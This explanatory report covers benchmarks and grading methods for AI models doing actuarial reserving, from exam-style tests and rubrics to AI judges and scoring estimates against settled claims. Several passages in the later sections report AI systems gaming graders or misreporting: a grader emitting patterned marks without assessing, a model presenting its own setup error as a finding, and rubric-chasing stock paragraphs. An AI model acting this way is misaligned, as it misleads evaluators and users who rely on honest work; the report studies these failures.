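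The humans may also have had an advantage on the practical tasks, because they could try a formula in Excel and correct it, whereas an AI model had to reply with one block of code, which the testers then ran. An AI model that could inspect its own results might close some of the gap. However, few failures occurred because the AI models couldn't start the task. Most of their errors involved misusing functions or choosing and calculating the wrong actuarial model.

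GPT-5.5's case score also varied by question source, from 43.4% on questions from Britain's IFoA to 74.0% on those from the 13 smaller associations. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to local regulation. The associations also write different kinds of case, so the rewritten questions may have differed in difficulty.

Whether the best models beat the humans overall depends on how the benchmark's three parts are weighted. The humans lead if the parts count equally. If every question counts equally, GPT-5.5 scores 87.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.3%, while the humans would score about 84%. This weighting favours the models because knowledge questions make up four fifths of the benchmark. An insurer that wants help with reserving would learn more from the separate scores than from either average.

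### Questions that AI models write

Exam questions are expensive to write and may already be in a model's training data. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), a benchmark by a researcher at TH Köln in Germany, uses language models to write new ones.

The process starts with a learning objective from the International Actuarial Association's syllabus. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns it into a Wikipedia search, and a cheaper model summarises the articles. Claude then drafts a question, its correct answer and a justification. OpenAI's o3 checks the draft for factual errors, ambiguity and missing assumptions, and Claude gets one chance to fix any problems. Claude then writes three wrong options, each based on a particular mistake, and o3 checks those too. For example, one question gives the variance of a random quantity's logarithm and asks what it becomes when the quantity is squared. The correct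 answer is four times the original variance, and one of the wrong options is twice the original.

Under Schmidt's rules, a question must have a single best answer under every reasonable interpretation and include any assumption needed to make that answer unique. A question about the insurer's reserve would fail this test because growth factors of 1.20 and 1.325 are both defensible. Claude could fix the question by adding "assume that case reserves have become stronger", but the candidate would then have no judgement to make. Schmidt also notes that Wikipedia covers national actuarial standards poorly, which rules out many questions about professional conduct.

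The checker flagged about three in five drafts. Claude repaired roughly three quarters of these, and the rest stayed in the pool with a warning label. For the multiple-choice test, Schmidt then took 200 questions and kept the 100 that the tested models most often got wrong. This selection can favour questions with a faulty key, since a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Four models matched the key on 98 of the 100, which suggests that few such questions remained.

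Schmidt also had models answer 100 questions in free text, without options. An AI judge, a language model used as a grader, compared each final answer with the key. The best score was 87%, which Schmidt takes as evidence that options inflate the scores of the strongest models. Options can raise a score because a model may rule out three wrong answers without being able to work out the right one.

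But the two tests contain different questions, so the 11-point difference doesn't measure the effect of removing the options. Calculations make up 46 of the multiple-choice questions and all 100 of the free-text ones. Schmidt also drew the free-text questions from a separate pool. A cleaner experiment would give each model the same questions in both forms.

Some weaker models scored 10 to 20 points higher in free text than in multiple choice. Schmidt attributes this to the judge accepting small numerical differences. The instructions may also have contributed. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter but could show their working in free text, which helps models that do not otherwise reason before they answer.

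The required format had a larger effect in AEPC-QA, a test of 807 multiple-choice questions from handbooks used to certify insurance representatives in Quebec. Beauchemin and Khoury (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance*, tested 51 models with and without access to relevant documents. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 78.7% with documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.7% without them and 14.1% with them, which is worse than guessing. This was partly because it wrote long explanations instead of the single letter the marking program required, so it could lose the mark even if its reasoning was right. Beauchemin and Khoury recommend that future tests require written justifications and include longer conversations. Burning Cost (2026), an unsigned blog on insurance pricing, objects that AEPC-QA tests memory of regulations and includes none of the work a pricing actuary does.

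CUFEInse, a Chinese benchmark of 14,430 insurance questions, includes some written answers. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, preferred objective questions to avoid subjective marking. A program checks short answers for keywords and logical completeness. It checks actuarial answers for a formula, the steps of the calculation and a result. A keyword check can confirm that an answer contains a formula, but not that the formula suits the insurer. Two experts re-marked questions where the program's error rate exceeded 5%. In the actuarial section, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.1 out of 100, while most of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 40.

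### The Casualty Actuarial Society's plan

In its *2026 Request for Proposals* (2026), the Casualty Actuarial Society asked researchers to design a benchmark closer to actuaries' daily work. The benchmark would use "perception" tasks, in which a model recognises, classifies or judges something that has a known correct answer. Examples include sorting claims by urgency, making underwriting decisions and flagging possible fraud. The society left out generative tasks, such as drafting the text of a reserve report, because they are harder to score reproducibly.

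Reserving is on the society's list, and the request suggests dividing it into sub-tasks such as recognising patterns in how claims develop and classifying claims by severity. The marking must use objective measures, including accuracy, the Brier score and log loss (both of which score stated probabilities), and F1, which combines how many of a model's flags are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The choice of measure matters because, if 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that flags no claims is 98% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

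The Casualty Actuarial Society plans to rerun the tests as developers release new models, and to add harder tasks once models solve the existing ones. Under its data rules, researchers may find, assemble or simulate the data, but the society must be able to publish all of it. This requirement would let others check the results, but would make it difficult to include an insurer's confidential claims files, where an actuary would look for the reason behind a jump in growth factors. Later models might also train on the published answers.

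The budget is at most $75,000. At the median US actuarial wage, that would pay for about 1,240 hours of an actuary's time if none of it went to software or the public website the society wants. The society planned to notify applicants on 26 October 2026 and reserved the right to award no contract. The final paper is due in June 2027.

### The case for testing the parts separately

Many steps in a reserve estimate have a correct answer even though the reserve itself does not. The table separates the steps in the insurer's estimate that have a correct answer from those that do not.

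| Step | Possible source of a fixed answer |
|---|---|
| Calculate the five past growth factors | Arithmetic |
| Notice that the last two are much higher | Arithmetic |
| Find the claims manager's instruction in the file | The document itself |
| Recognise that it affects case reserves | A label agreed by experts |
| Choose the factor for the current year | None, if the evidence conflicts |
| Calculate the reserve from the chosen factor | Arithmetic |

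The actuaries who produced Estimates A and B would agree on five of the six steps, so a tester could mark most of the work with little effort and without deciding which estimate is better. Marking each step separately would also show where a model went wrong. A reserve of $19.8 million could come from a considered view of litigation or from a failure to read the claims manager's instruction, and a tester could not tell which from the total alone.

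Reading documents is an especially useful skill to test. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, notes that actuaries have traditionally relied on structured data, although medical records and claims handlers' notes also contain valuable predictive information. There is usually a clear answer to whether a note mentions a lawyer, and a model that can't tell will have trouble judging whether litigation is increasing.

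Marking each step separately could give a model feedback in training that a single mark for the reserve would not. If all 16 responses to a question end in the wrong figure, DeepSeek's method rewards none of them, even though some may have completed more steps correctly than others.

### Why correct parts may not make a sound estimate

If a model gets each of the five checkable steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all five correctly only 77% of the time. A tester can measure the rate for all five by running the steps in sequence.

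More seriously, choices that are reasonable separately can be inconsistent together. Under ASOP No. 43, assumptions should not contradict one another, but marking them separately can hide a contradiction. In the variant of the example where the two actuaries also differ on growth after 36 months, A's later factor is 1.15 and B's is 1.25. Suppose a model combines A's 1.20 for the first period with B's 1.25 for the second, and so assumes stronger case reserves and then longer litigation. A competent actuary could choose either factor, so a tester who marked them separately could pass both. The combined ultimate is $30.0 million, the same as the chain-ladder result with a five-year average, so the total wouldn't reveal the problem either.

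Some checks on the whole estimate can also have fixed answers. Burning Cost proposes testing whether an AI model can spot contradictions between an assumptions document and the specification of the pricing model built on it. A tester could plant a contradiction and would then know the correct answer. A model that spots inconsistencies in someone else's work might still be inconsistent in its own.

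Dividing the work into sub-tasks also means that the model doesn't have to decide what to look for. Asking it whether a memo describes a change in case reserves, for example, tells it that the memo matters. In INS-ActBench's cases, models had to find the relevant evidence themselves, and Chen and colleagues attribute many of the models' errors to overlooking some of it. A test consisting only of sub-tasks could miss this weakness.

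### Labels that record decisions

The request for proposals also assumes that each task comes with a true label. For some tasks, an event supplies the label. For example, a tester can check a prediction that a claimant will sue against court records. For an underwriting decision, the insurer's files show whether an underwriter accepted the applicant, but that decision may have been a mistake.

Such labels could depend heavily on who made the decision, given the median difference of 55% between Kahneman's underwriters. If a benchmark used one underwriter's premiums as its key, a model could lose marks for agreeing with another underwriter. A model trained on those marks would learn the chosen underwriter's habits, including any tendency to charge too little.

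The same problem can affect yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two equally good underwriters agree on 80% of applications. If the first one's decisions are used as the answer key, the second scores 80%. A model that scores 90% is better than the second underwriter at imitating the first, but it may be no better at choosing risks. Fraud labels can have a similar flaw if they record which claims investigators considered suspicious, because a model that found a fraud they had missed would be marked wrong.

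A tester could ask several experts to label each case and keep only those on which they agree. This would make the key more dependable by removing many individual mistakes, but it would also remove cases like the insurer's reserve, where competent actuaries disagree because the evidence supports more than one answer.

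## Grading open-ended work with rubrics, experts and AI judges

A tester can keep the cases on which competent actuaries disagree by marking how a response reaches its figure. The usual tool is a rubric. Experts write down what a good response to the task would do and give each item a weight. A grader, either a person or an AI judge, decides which items the response satisfies, and the score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

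score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Before relying on the scores, the tester has several experts mark the same sample of responses and checks how often they agree with one another and with the AI judge.

### A rubric for the insurer's reserve

For the van and lorry insurer, a reserving actuary might write five criteria worth 100 points in total. The table shows how the actuaries behind Estimates A and B could each meet them using only the claims table.

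| Criterion | Points | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the growth factors have risen | 15 | Separates 1.30 and 1.35 from the three earlier factors | Does the same |
| Asks whether handlers changed how they set case reserves | 25 | Asks for the average case reserve at each age | Asks the claims manager |
| Compares two methods | 20 | Ultimates of $28.8m (chain ladder) and $27.9m (Bornhuetter-Ferguson) | Ultimates of $31.8m and $29.6m |
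| States a range for the reserve | 20 | $16.8m, or up to $19.8m if litigation is lengthening | $19.8m, or down to $16.8m if case reserves are stronger |
| Records the reason for the chosen factor | 20 | Thinks case reserves have become stronger | Thinks cases are taking longer to settle |

Both responses score 100, although their reserves differ by $3.0 million. The rubric measures the actuary's conduct much more than the figure. The US standards allow two actuaries to reach different reasonable results, so a test of professional conduct should probably let both pass. But an insurer has to pay the claims however good the reasoning is. A model that always chose the lower reading and gave good reasons would earn full marks on every file, while the insurer's reserves would fall short wherever the higher reading was right.

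The rubric can also miss plain mistakes. None of the five criteria requires the actuary to allow for growth after 36 months, so a response that left it out could still score 100. A script can recalculate the reserve from the factors in the response, and the tester can set the score to zero if the result doesn't match the reserve the response gives. The tester can also deduct points for contradictory assumptions about growth before and after 36 months.

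Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Suppose one response meets every criterion except asking about case reserves, and scores 75. A second notices the rise, asks about case reserves and records its reasons, but uses only one method and gives no range, so it scores 60. An actuary who thought the question about case reserves was by far the most important criterion might give it 60 points and the others 10 each, and the second response would then score 80 and the first 40. Experts who disagree about a reserve may find it easier to agree on what a careful analysis includes, but they still have to agree on how many points each part should get.

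Liu and Sundaram (2026), in *Your AI should earn underwriting authority the way a new underwriter does*, point out that insurers already have some of the material for a rubric, because senior underwriters regularly review a sample of files against the company's guidelines. They suggest turning those reviews into weighted criteria with partial credit, starting with 20 files that experienced underwriters have already reviewed. They would record each file's date and the guidelines and rate level at the time, because a decision that was right in one market can look wrong in another. The same approach would suit a reserving department that keeps its peer reviews. Liu and Sundaram work for Mercor, which builds such evaluations, so the article is partly a sales pitch.

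Their criteria are also more specific than the five above. For example, if the valuation of the fifth building in a file is out of date, the AI has to say so. A grader can check that quickly, but two graders could easily disagree about whether a response "considers data quality".

### How far graders agree

The simplest check is the percentage of marks on which two graders agree, but this can make weak graders look good. Suppose an actuary and an AI judge each find that 90 of 100 responses ask about case reserves, and they give the same mark to 90 responses. If both had handed out their marks at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

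κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

*Leveraging AI for Competency Assessments* (Orfanos and Kopoin, 2026) reports that in 2024 Grévisse and colleagues found kappas of 0.45 to 0.62 between language models and human graders in medical education. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Human experts may agree with one another little more often than chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to use expert preferences to build a test of AI safety research planning, a field with no answer key. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. When two researchers compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

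Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. To avoid counting agreement that came only from partners persuading each other, they compared each researcher with the two in the other pair. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised preferences. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. The transcripts show that some of the original disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal.

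For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences held with strong confidence in which the two scores were at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which estimated agreement was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Actuaries could use the same procedure to write an answer key or to settle the weights in a rubric. An hour's discussion would probably expose a misread table, and might reveal that one actuary knew about a change in the claims department. However, the strong-confidence filter discarded more than four fifths of the comparisons between researchers. In reserving, it would tend to keep the obvious mistakes and drop the files where the evidence supports both A and B. It would also keep a disputed file if one of the actuaries was very sure.

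### Tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of AI on professional tasks, uses comparison instead of a published list of criteria. Its tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The occupations include financial analysts and financial managers but not actuaries. OpenAI, which built the test, reported in 2025 that the best models were approaching the experts in quality.

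OpenAI also released 220 of the tasks with an automated grader. The grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. The two figures are close, but even the experts disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Averaging a model's results over many tasks partly cancels out these disagreements, but an insurer that wants to know whether one particular reserve report is sound has only one result to go on.

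The comparison method would also work poorly for the insurer's reserve. An expert who favoured the litigation explanation might prefer a report with Estimate B to a better-argued one with Estimate A, and readers could not tell why from the verdict. With a rubric, the grader has to mark the argument separately from the estimate.

OpenAI's HealthBench, also released in 2025, is closer to the reserve rubric. 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses against them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative points let physicians penalise dangerous advice in an otherwise helpful answer. An actuary could use them to penalise a reserve report that hides a known change in the data.

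Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each with a rubric. An AI agent works through files and office software, and each task can take hours. Liu and Sundaram wrote in August 2026 that the leading model passed 43.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards have since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor has also released a revised version of the test, so better models may account for only part of the rise.

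Other testers ask whether a client would accept the work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's output on freelance projects, such as architecture and data analysis, with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) left insurance out of *GDPx*, their benchmark of high-value professional work, because they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars elsewhere. None of these tests closely matches reserving, so an insurer would have to build its own.

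### Marking against an employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI built a test of that kind from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group's researchers gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

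In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked AI models' results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing an experiment that someone could run.

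In a weighted sum, several small successes can make up for a serious failure. On the reserve rubric, a response that never asks about case reserves still scores 75, though a chief actuary might refuse to sign it. A tester can address this by making some criteria compulsory, so that missing any one of them fails the response, and by reporting the pass rate alongside the average score.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

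The 17-point gap is evidence that marking real work by hand can pick up differences that standard benchmarks miss. But the test is small and reflects one employer's standards. The people who set those standards also do the jobs themselves, and may be harder to please than an outside client. Similarly, if a reserving department based a rubric on its own habits, an actuary from another insurer might lose marks for a sound method that the department doesn't use.

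### How AI judges go wrong

Human marking on this scale takes a lot of time, so most developers use an AI judge for at least part of it. Baig and colleagues tested whether current models could stand in for their researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while almost all the others scored within the range expected from chance. Each score has a margin of about ±10 points because the test has only 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

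The test may be unfair to both people and models. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal (90 minutes for five groups of three), and a reader commenting on *TASTE* thought neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. An actuary would also want more time to review a reserve. Extra thinking helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

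When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and average the answers. This removes the advantage of coming first but doesn't improve the judge's reasons for choosing. Baig and colleagues averaged in this way, and the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

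Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on about 23% of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A judge with this bias might mark down an actuary who was asked for "the reserve" and replied that the answer depends on whether the insurer wants a mean or a high estimate.

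Good presentation can also mislead a judge. Orfanos and Kopoin cite Grévisse and colleagues' finding that language models were lenient towards medical answers that were well structured but weak in substance. Judges have also tended to favour long answers. A rubric only partly corrects for this, because a longer response is more likely to mention whatever a criterion requires. A fluent ten-page reserve report could therefore outscore a two-page memo whose writer found the claims manager's instruction.

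AI judges also commonly prefer their own output. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by Epoch's staff. This bias matters when a developer uses one model to grade another from the same family, and even more when the developer uses the grader's marks in training.

Orfanos and Kopoin report a similar preference in actuarial education, but their figures support it less well. They had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models turn two student cases from the Society of Actuaries into 144 shorter exercises, each meant to assess one skill, such as communication or strategic insight. Six AI graders then marked every exercise out of 25. The study used no human graders and no students did the exercises, so it shows how AI judges rate assignments rather than actuarial work.

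The panel that Orfanos and Kopoin preferred had two Claude graders and two Gemini graders, who gave an average of 19.19 to exercises from their own model family and 17.77 to the rest. The gap seems to come from ChatGPT's exercises, which are all in the second group. Both families marked them low, and they may simply have been worse. The panel's average was 18.93 for Claude's exercises and 19.60 for Gemini's. Together with the 19.19, these averages imply that the Claude and Gemini graders gave each other's exercises about 19.34, slightly more than they gave their own.

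Orfanos and Kopoin's findings on consistency are more useful. They measured it with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the variation in a panel's marks comes from the exercises rather than from disagreements between graders. The panel of all six graders scored 0.581. The best panel of four scored 0.740, above the 0.70 that they treat as the minimum for assessments with moderate stakes. They found this panel by trying all 63 possible combinations of graders on the same 144 exercises, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. A consistent panel can also be inaccurate, since four judges who all overrate fluent writing will agree with one another.

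Clearer criteria would have removed little of the disagreement. Differences in how the four graders read the criteria explained 2.3% of the variation in marks, while their individual reactions to particular exercises explained 24.3%. If judges of reserve reports showed the same pattern, adding judges or having an actuary settle the disputed reports would help more than rewriting the rubric.

Orfanos and Kopoin told one of the two ChatGPT graders to keep to set standards of severity and to spread out its marks. It produced totals in repeating patterns, such as 23, 19, 13 and 21, 17, 11, apparently to meet those targets without assessing the exercises. Its marks showed almost no agreement with the other graders' marks, but they looked normal on a standard measure of how well a grader separates good work from bad, so a tester who checked only the spread of marks would have kept the grader.

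### Rubric scores as a reward

A rubric score is a number, so a developer can use it to train a model as well as to test it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the method. Each question has a list of weighted criteria, a judge marks the model's responses against them, and the weighted score becomes the reward. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the only criterion is a match with the known answer.

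In the reserve example, the rubric's extra criteria let a model learn even when all 16 of its responses fall within the accepted range. A range check alone would teach it nothing, because every response would pass. Suppose a judge using the rubric gives 4 responses 100 and takes 25 points off the other 12 for not asking about case reserves. The average is 81.25 and the standard deviation about 10.8, so the four get +1.73 and the others −0.58, which makes the model more likely to ask about case reserves.

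A rubric also reduces the cost of experts. If an actuary at the median US wage took four hours to write criteria for one claims file, criteria for 1,000 files would cost about $242,000. Having actuaries mark every response in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would cost about $54 million. With a rubric, the developer would also have to pay for the AI judge. A run of that size would go through each of the 1,000 files more than 300 times, giving the model many chances to learn what earns marks.

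In *Rubrics as Rewards*, models trained on rubric scores did up to about 30% better on HealthBench than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. This is good evidence that a model learns more from separate criteria than from an overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a rubric and an AI judge, so the experiment shows that a model trained to satisfy one set of medical criteria does better on another, but not how much of the gain a physician would notice in practice.

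Developers can combine verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open ones. In reserving, for example, a script could check the arithmetic and a judge could mark the explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which the two kinds of reward did better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, involve subject experts in designing rubric rewards for AI agents.

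The danger is that the model learns to meet the criteria without doing the work behind them. A single paragraph could collect most of the points in the reserve rubric:

*Recent development factors appear elevated. Management should confirm whether case-reserving practices have changed. We considered two methods and a range of outcomes, and selected our factor after weighing the available evidence.*

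Apart from the figures, the model's paragraph would fit almost any claims file. It would be wrong for an insurer whose factors had been flat for five years. If the file contained the claims manager's instruction, asking whether practices had changed would show that the model hadn't read it. A judge applying the five criteria in a hurry might still give the paragraph full marks, and training on those marks would make such paragraphs more common.

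In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra produced work that had the right form but the wrong content. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on response length too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader whose criterion required only "states the key finding" would have given it the mark. Hong and colleagues caught the error because they checked how the finding came about.

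Neither that error nor the commentary on OpenAI's latest model shows that training on rubrics was the cause, though the commentary suggests it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a finished product. A direct test would train a model on one rubric, have independent actuaries mark its reports during training, and check whether the rubric score kept rising after the actuaries' marks stopped improving. DeepSeek cut short its use of a reward model because of this kind of grader exploitation.

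### Expert-trained judges and hidden criteria

Defenders of rubrics can reply that these faults belong to general-purpose judges and predictable criteria, and that developers can improve both.

The best evidence for the first part comes from science. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Ready-made AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and telling the judges to act as scientists or giving them relevant literature made little difference. A fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, trained on the scientists' ratings, beat leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

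So a judge can learn expert preferences that instructions alone do not teach it. The study used 25,139 sets of ratings. Collecting that many for reserve reports would cost about $253,000, at ten minutes each and the median actuarial wage, which a large insurer or a professional body could afford. But the judge would also learn the raters' shared habits. If most of them used a five-year average whenever the evidence was unclear, it would probably mark down an actuary who had a good reason not to. Human reviewers also often disagree, so a judge that is as consistent as they are will still make many decisions that a second expert would reverse.

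Hidden criteria make it harder for a model to tailor its answer to the judge. The tester can put a specific fact in the file, such as the claims manager's memo about case reserves, and give marks for using it, but leave it out of the prompt. The tester can also write a second version of the file that has the same claims table but adds court records showing that cases now take longer. The stock paragraph is the same for both versions and misses the hidden criterion each time. A model that reads the file should lean towards Estimate A in the first version and Estimate B in the second.

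This works well in a test that a model takes once. In training, the model never sees the criteria, but its reward depends on them, and over hundreds of attempts it can learn that mentioning memos raises its reward. The developer has to keep writing new files in which the important fact is somewhere else, and hold some back from training to test whether the skill carries over. Planted facts are also less help with the hardest cases. If the file contains both the memo and the court records, the criteria can require the model to discuss each of them, but the test-maker again has to accept either reserve.

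Liu and Sundaram suggest using later events to revise the criteria. When underwriters repeatedly overrule an AI system that scored well, the scorecard is probably missing something, and claims can eventually show which criteria mattered. For the reserve rubric, the insurer would have to keep the scores and estimates until the claims had settled, then check whether analyses that earned the 25 points for asking about case reserves came closer to the final cost than those that did not.

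## Scoring estimates against the claims that follow

Once the claims have settled, a tester can also score the estimate itself, regardless of how well the response explained it. In outcome tracking, the tester records dated estimates and later scores them against what happened, without needing a rubric or an AI judge. Suppose the van and lorry insurer's accident year ends up costing $31.0 million. Estimate A, at $28.8 million, was $2.2 million too low, and Estimate B, at $31.8 million, was $0.8 million too high.

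### A protocol for an AI model

An insurer could track an AI model's estimates beside its actuary's in five steps.

1. Freeze the inputs. The tester saves the claims table, documents and premium data as they stood on the valuation date, along with the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings. If the model can search the web, the tester also saves what it found.
2. Record a dated estimate. The model gives an ultimate, the growth factors behind it and a probability distribution, such as a mean and standard deviation or a set of percentiles. Someone outside the test, perhaps the insurer's internal auditor, keeps a copy that nobody can edit.
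3. Run the actuary's estimate in parallel. The actuary works from the same file with the same cut-off date, also gives a distribution, and doesn't see the model's answer. The insurer books the actuary's figure and does nothing with the model's.
4. Wait until a date chosen at the start, by which nearly all the claims should have settled.
5. Score both estimates by a rule also chosen at the start.

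A language model can give different answers to the same file, so if the tester runs it ten times, the protocol has to specify beforehand whether the first answer or the average counts. Otherwise, the tester could later pick the run that came closest. The actuary and the model should also make their estimates without seeing each other's. An actuary who saw the model's $31.8 million might raise a lower figure, and the test would no longer compare two separate opinions.

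A fixed formula provides a useful third estimate for comparison. The chain ladder with a five-year average gave $30.0 million, which was $1.0 million too low. The judgement in Estimate B therefore improved slightly on the formula, while the judgement in Estimate A more than doubled the error.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an AI model's reserve estimates with the final cost of the claims. A model's estimate from early 2025 would still be less than two years old, which is long enough for most home insurance claims to settle but not for serious injury claims. The evidence on scoring estimates this way comes from actuaries' own formulas and forecasts.

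### Error, bias and calibration

The error is the estimate minus the outcome, so a negative error means the estimate was too low. Estimate A was too low by 7% of the ultimate. But the insurer had already paid $12.0 million when the actuary made the estimate, so only the other $19.0 million was uncertain, and the reserve was 12% short of that amount.

If the record includes the growth factors, the tester can see how much each one contributed to the error. Suppose reported claims grow by a factor of 1.30 to $26.0 million at 36 months, and then by a further factor of about 1.19. Estimate A used 1.20 for the first step, which made it $2.4 million too low, but its factor for the later years was slightly high and offset $0.2 million of that. Estimate B was too high by $0.6 million on the first step and $0.2 million on the second. Pension actuaries already do something similar. According to a Mercatus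 Center critique of US Social Security forecasts, most pension plans periodically compare results with projections, one assumption at a time.

Bias is the average error over many estimates. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecaster who is $5 million too high one year and $5 million too low the next has no bias but isn't accurate. The mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, counts both errors.

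The choice between squared and absolute error affects what a model should answer. The actuary who thought there was a 70% chance that A's reading was right and a 30% chance that B's was would expect an absolute error of $0.90 million from the median reserve of $16.8 million, and $1.26 million from the mean of $17.7 million. Under squared error, the mean does better. A tester who asks for a mean and then scores by absolute error will penalise the model for following the instructions.

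A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Across many 80% ranges, about 80% should contain the final cost. Suppose Estimate A came with a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of $1 million, its 80% range would run from $27.5 million to $30.1 million and miss the outcome. With a standard deviation of $3 million, the range would run from $25.0 million to $32.6 million and contain it.

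A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Someone who gave the same wide range for every accident year, based on the industry's history, might be right 80% of the time without telling the insurer anything about any particular year.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Counting how often the outcome falls inside the stated range is a poor way to score a forecaster, because a forecaster can score perfectly by stating an enormous range. A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving the best score, on average, to forecasters who state what they believe. Two such rules suit claims estimates.

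The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome *y*. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

log score = ln f(y) = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses F(x), the forecast probability that the cost will be no more than x. A perfect forecast would have F jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and the CRPS adds up the squared gaps between the actual forecast and that jump:

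CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. For a normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ the standard normal distribution and density, this becomes:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in dollars, and lower scores are better. If an actuary gave a single figure rather than a distribution, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the tester can score that actuary on the same scale.

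The table scores four forecasts against the final cost of $31.0 million, working in millions of dollars.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Percentile where the outcome fell | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A ($28.8m) | $1m | 99th | −3.34 | $1.65m |
| Estimate A ($28.8m) | $3m | 77th | −2.29 | $1.32m |
| Estimate B ($31.8m) | $3m | 39th | −2.05 | $0.79m |
| Estimate B ($31.8m) | $1m | 21st | −1.24 | $0.48m |

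Overconfidence lowered Estimate A's log score more than its choice of factor did. Stating a standard deviation of $1 million instead of $3 million lost 1.05 points, while using A's factor instead of B's, with the wider distribution, lost only 0.23. Under the CRPS, the factor mattered more, worsening the score by $0.53 million compared with $0.33 million for overconfidence. The log score drops sharply when a forecaster treats what happened as almost impossible, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in line with the distance missed. An insurer worried about insolvency might prefer the log score for that reason, but it should choose a rule before it knows which estimate would score better.

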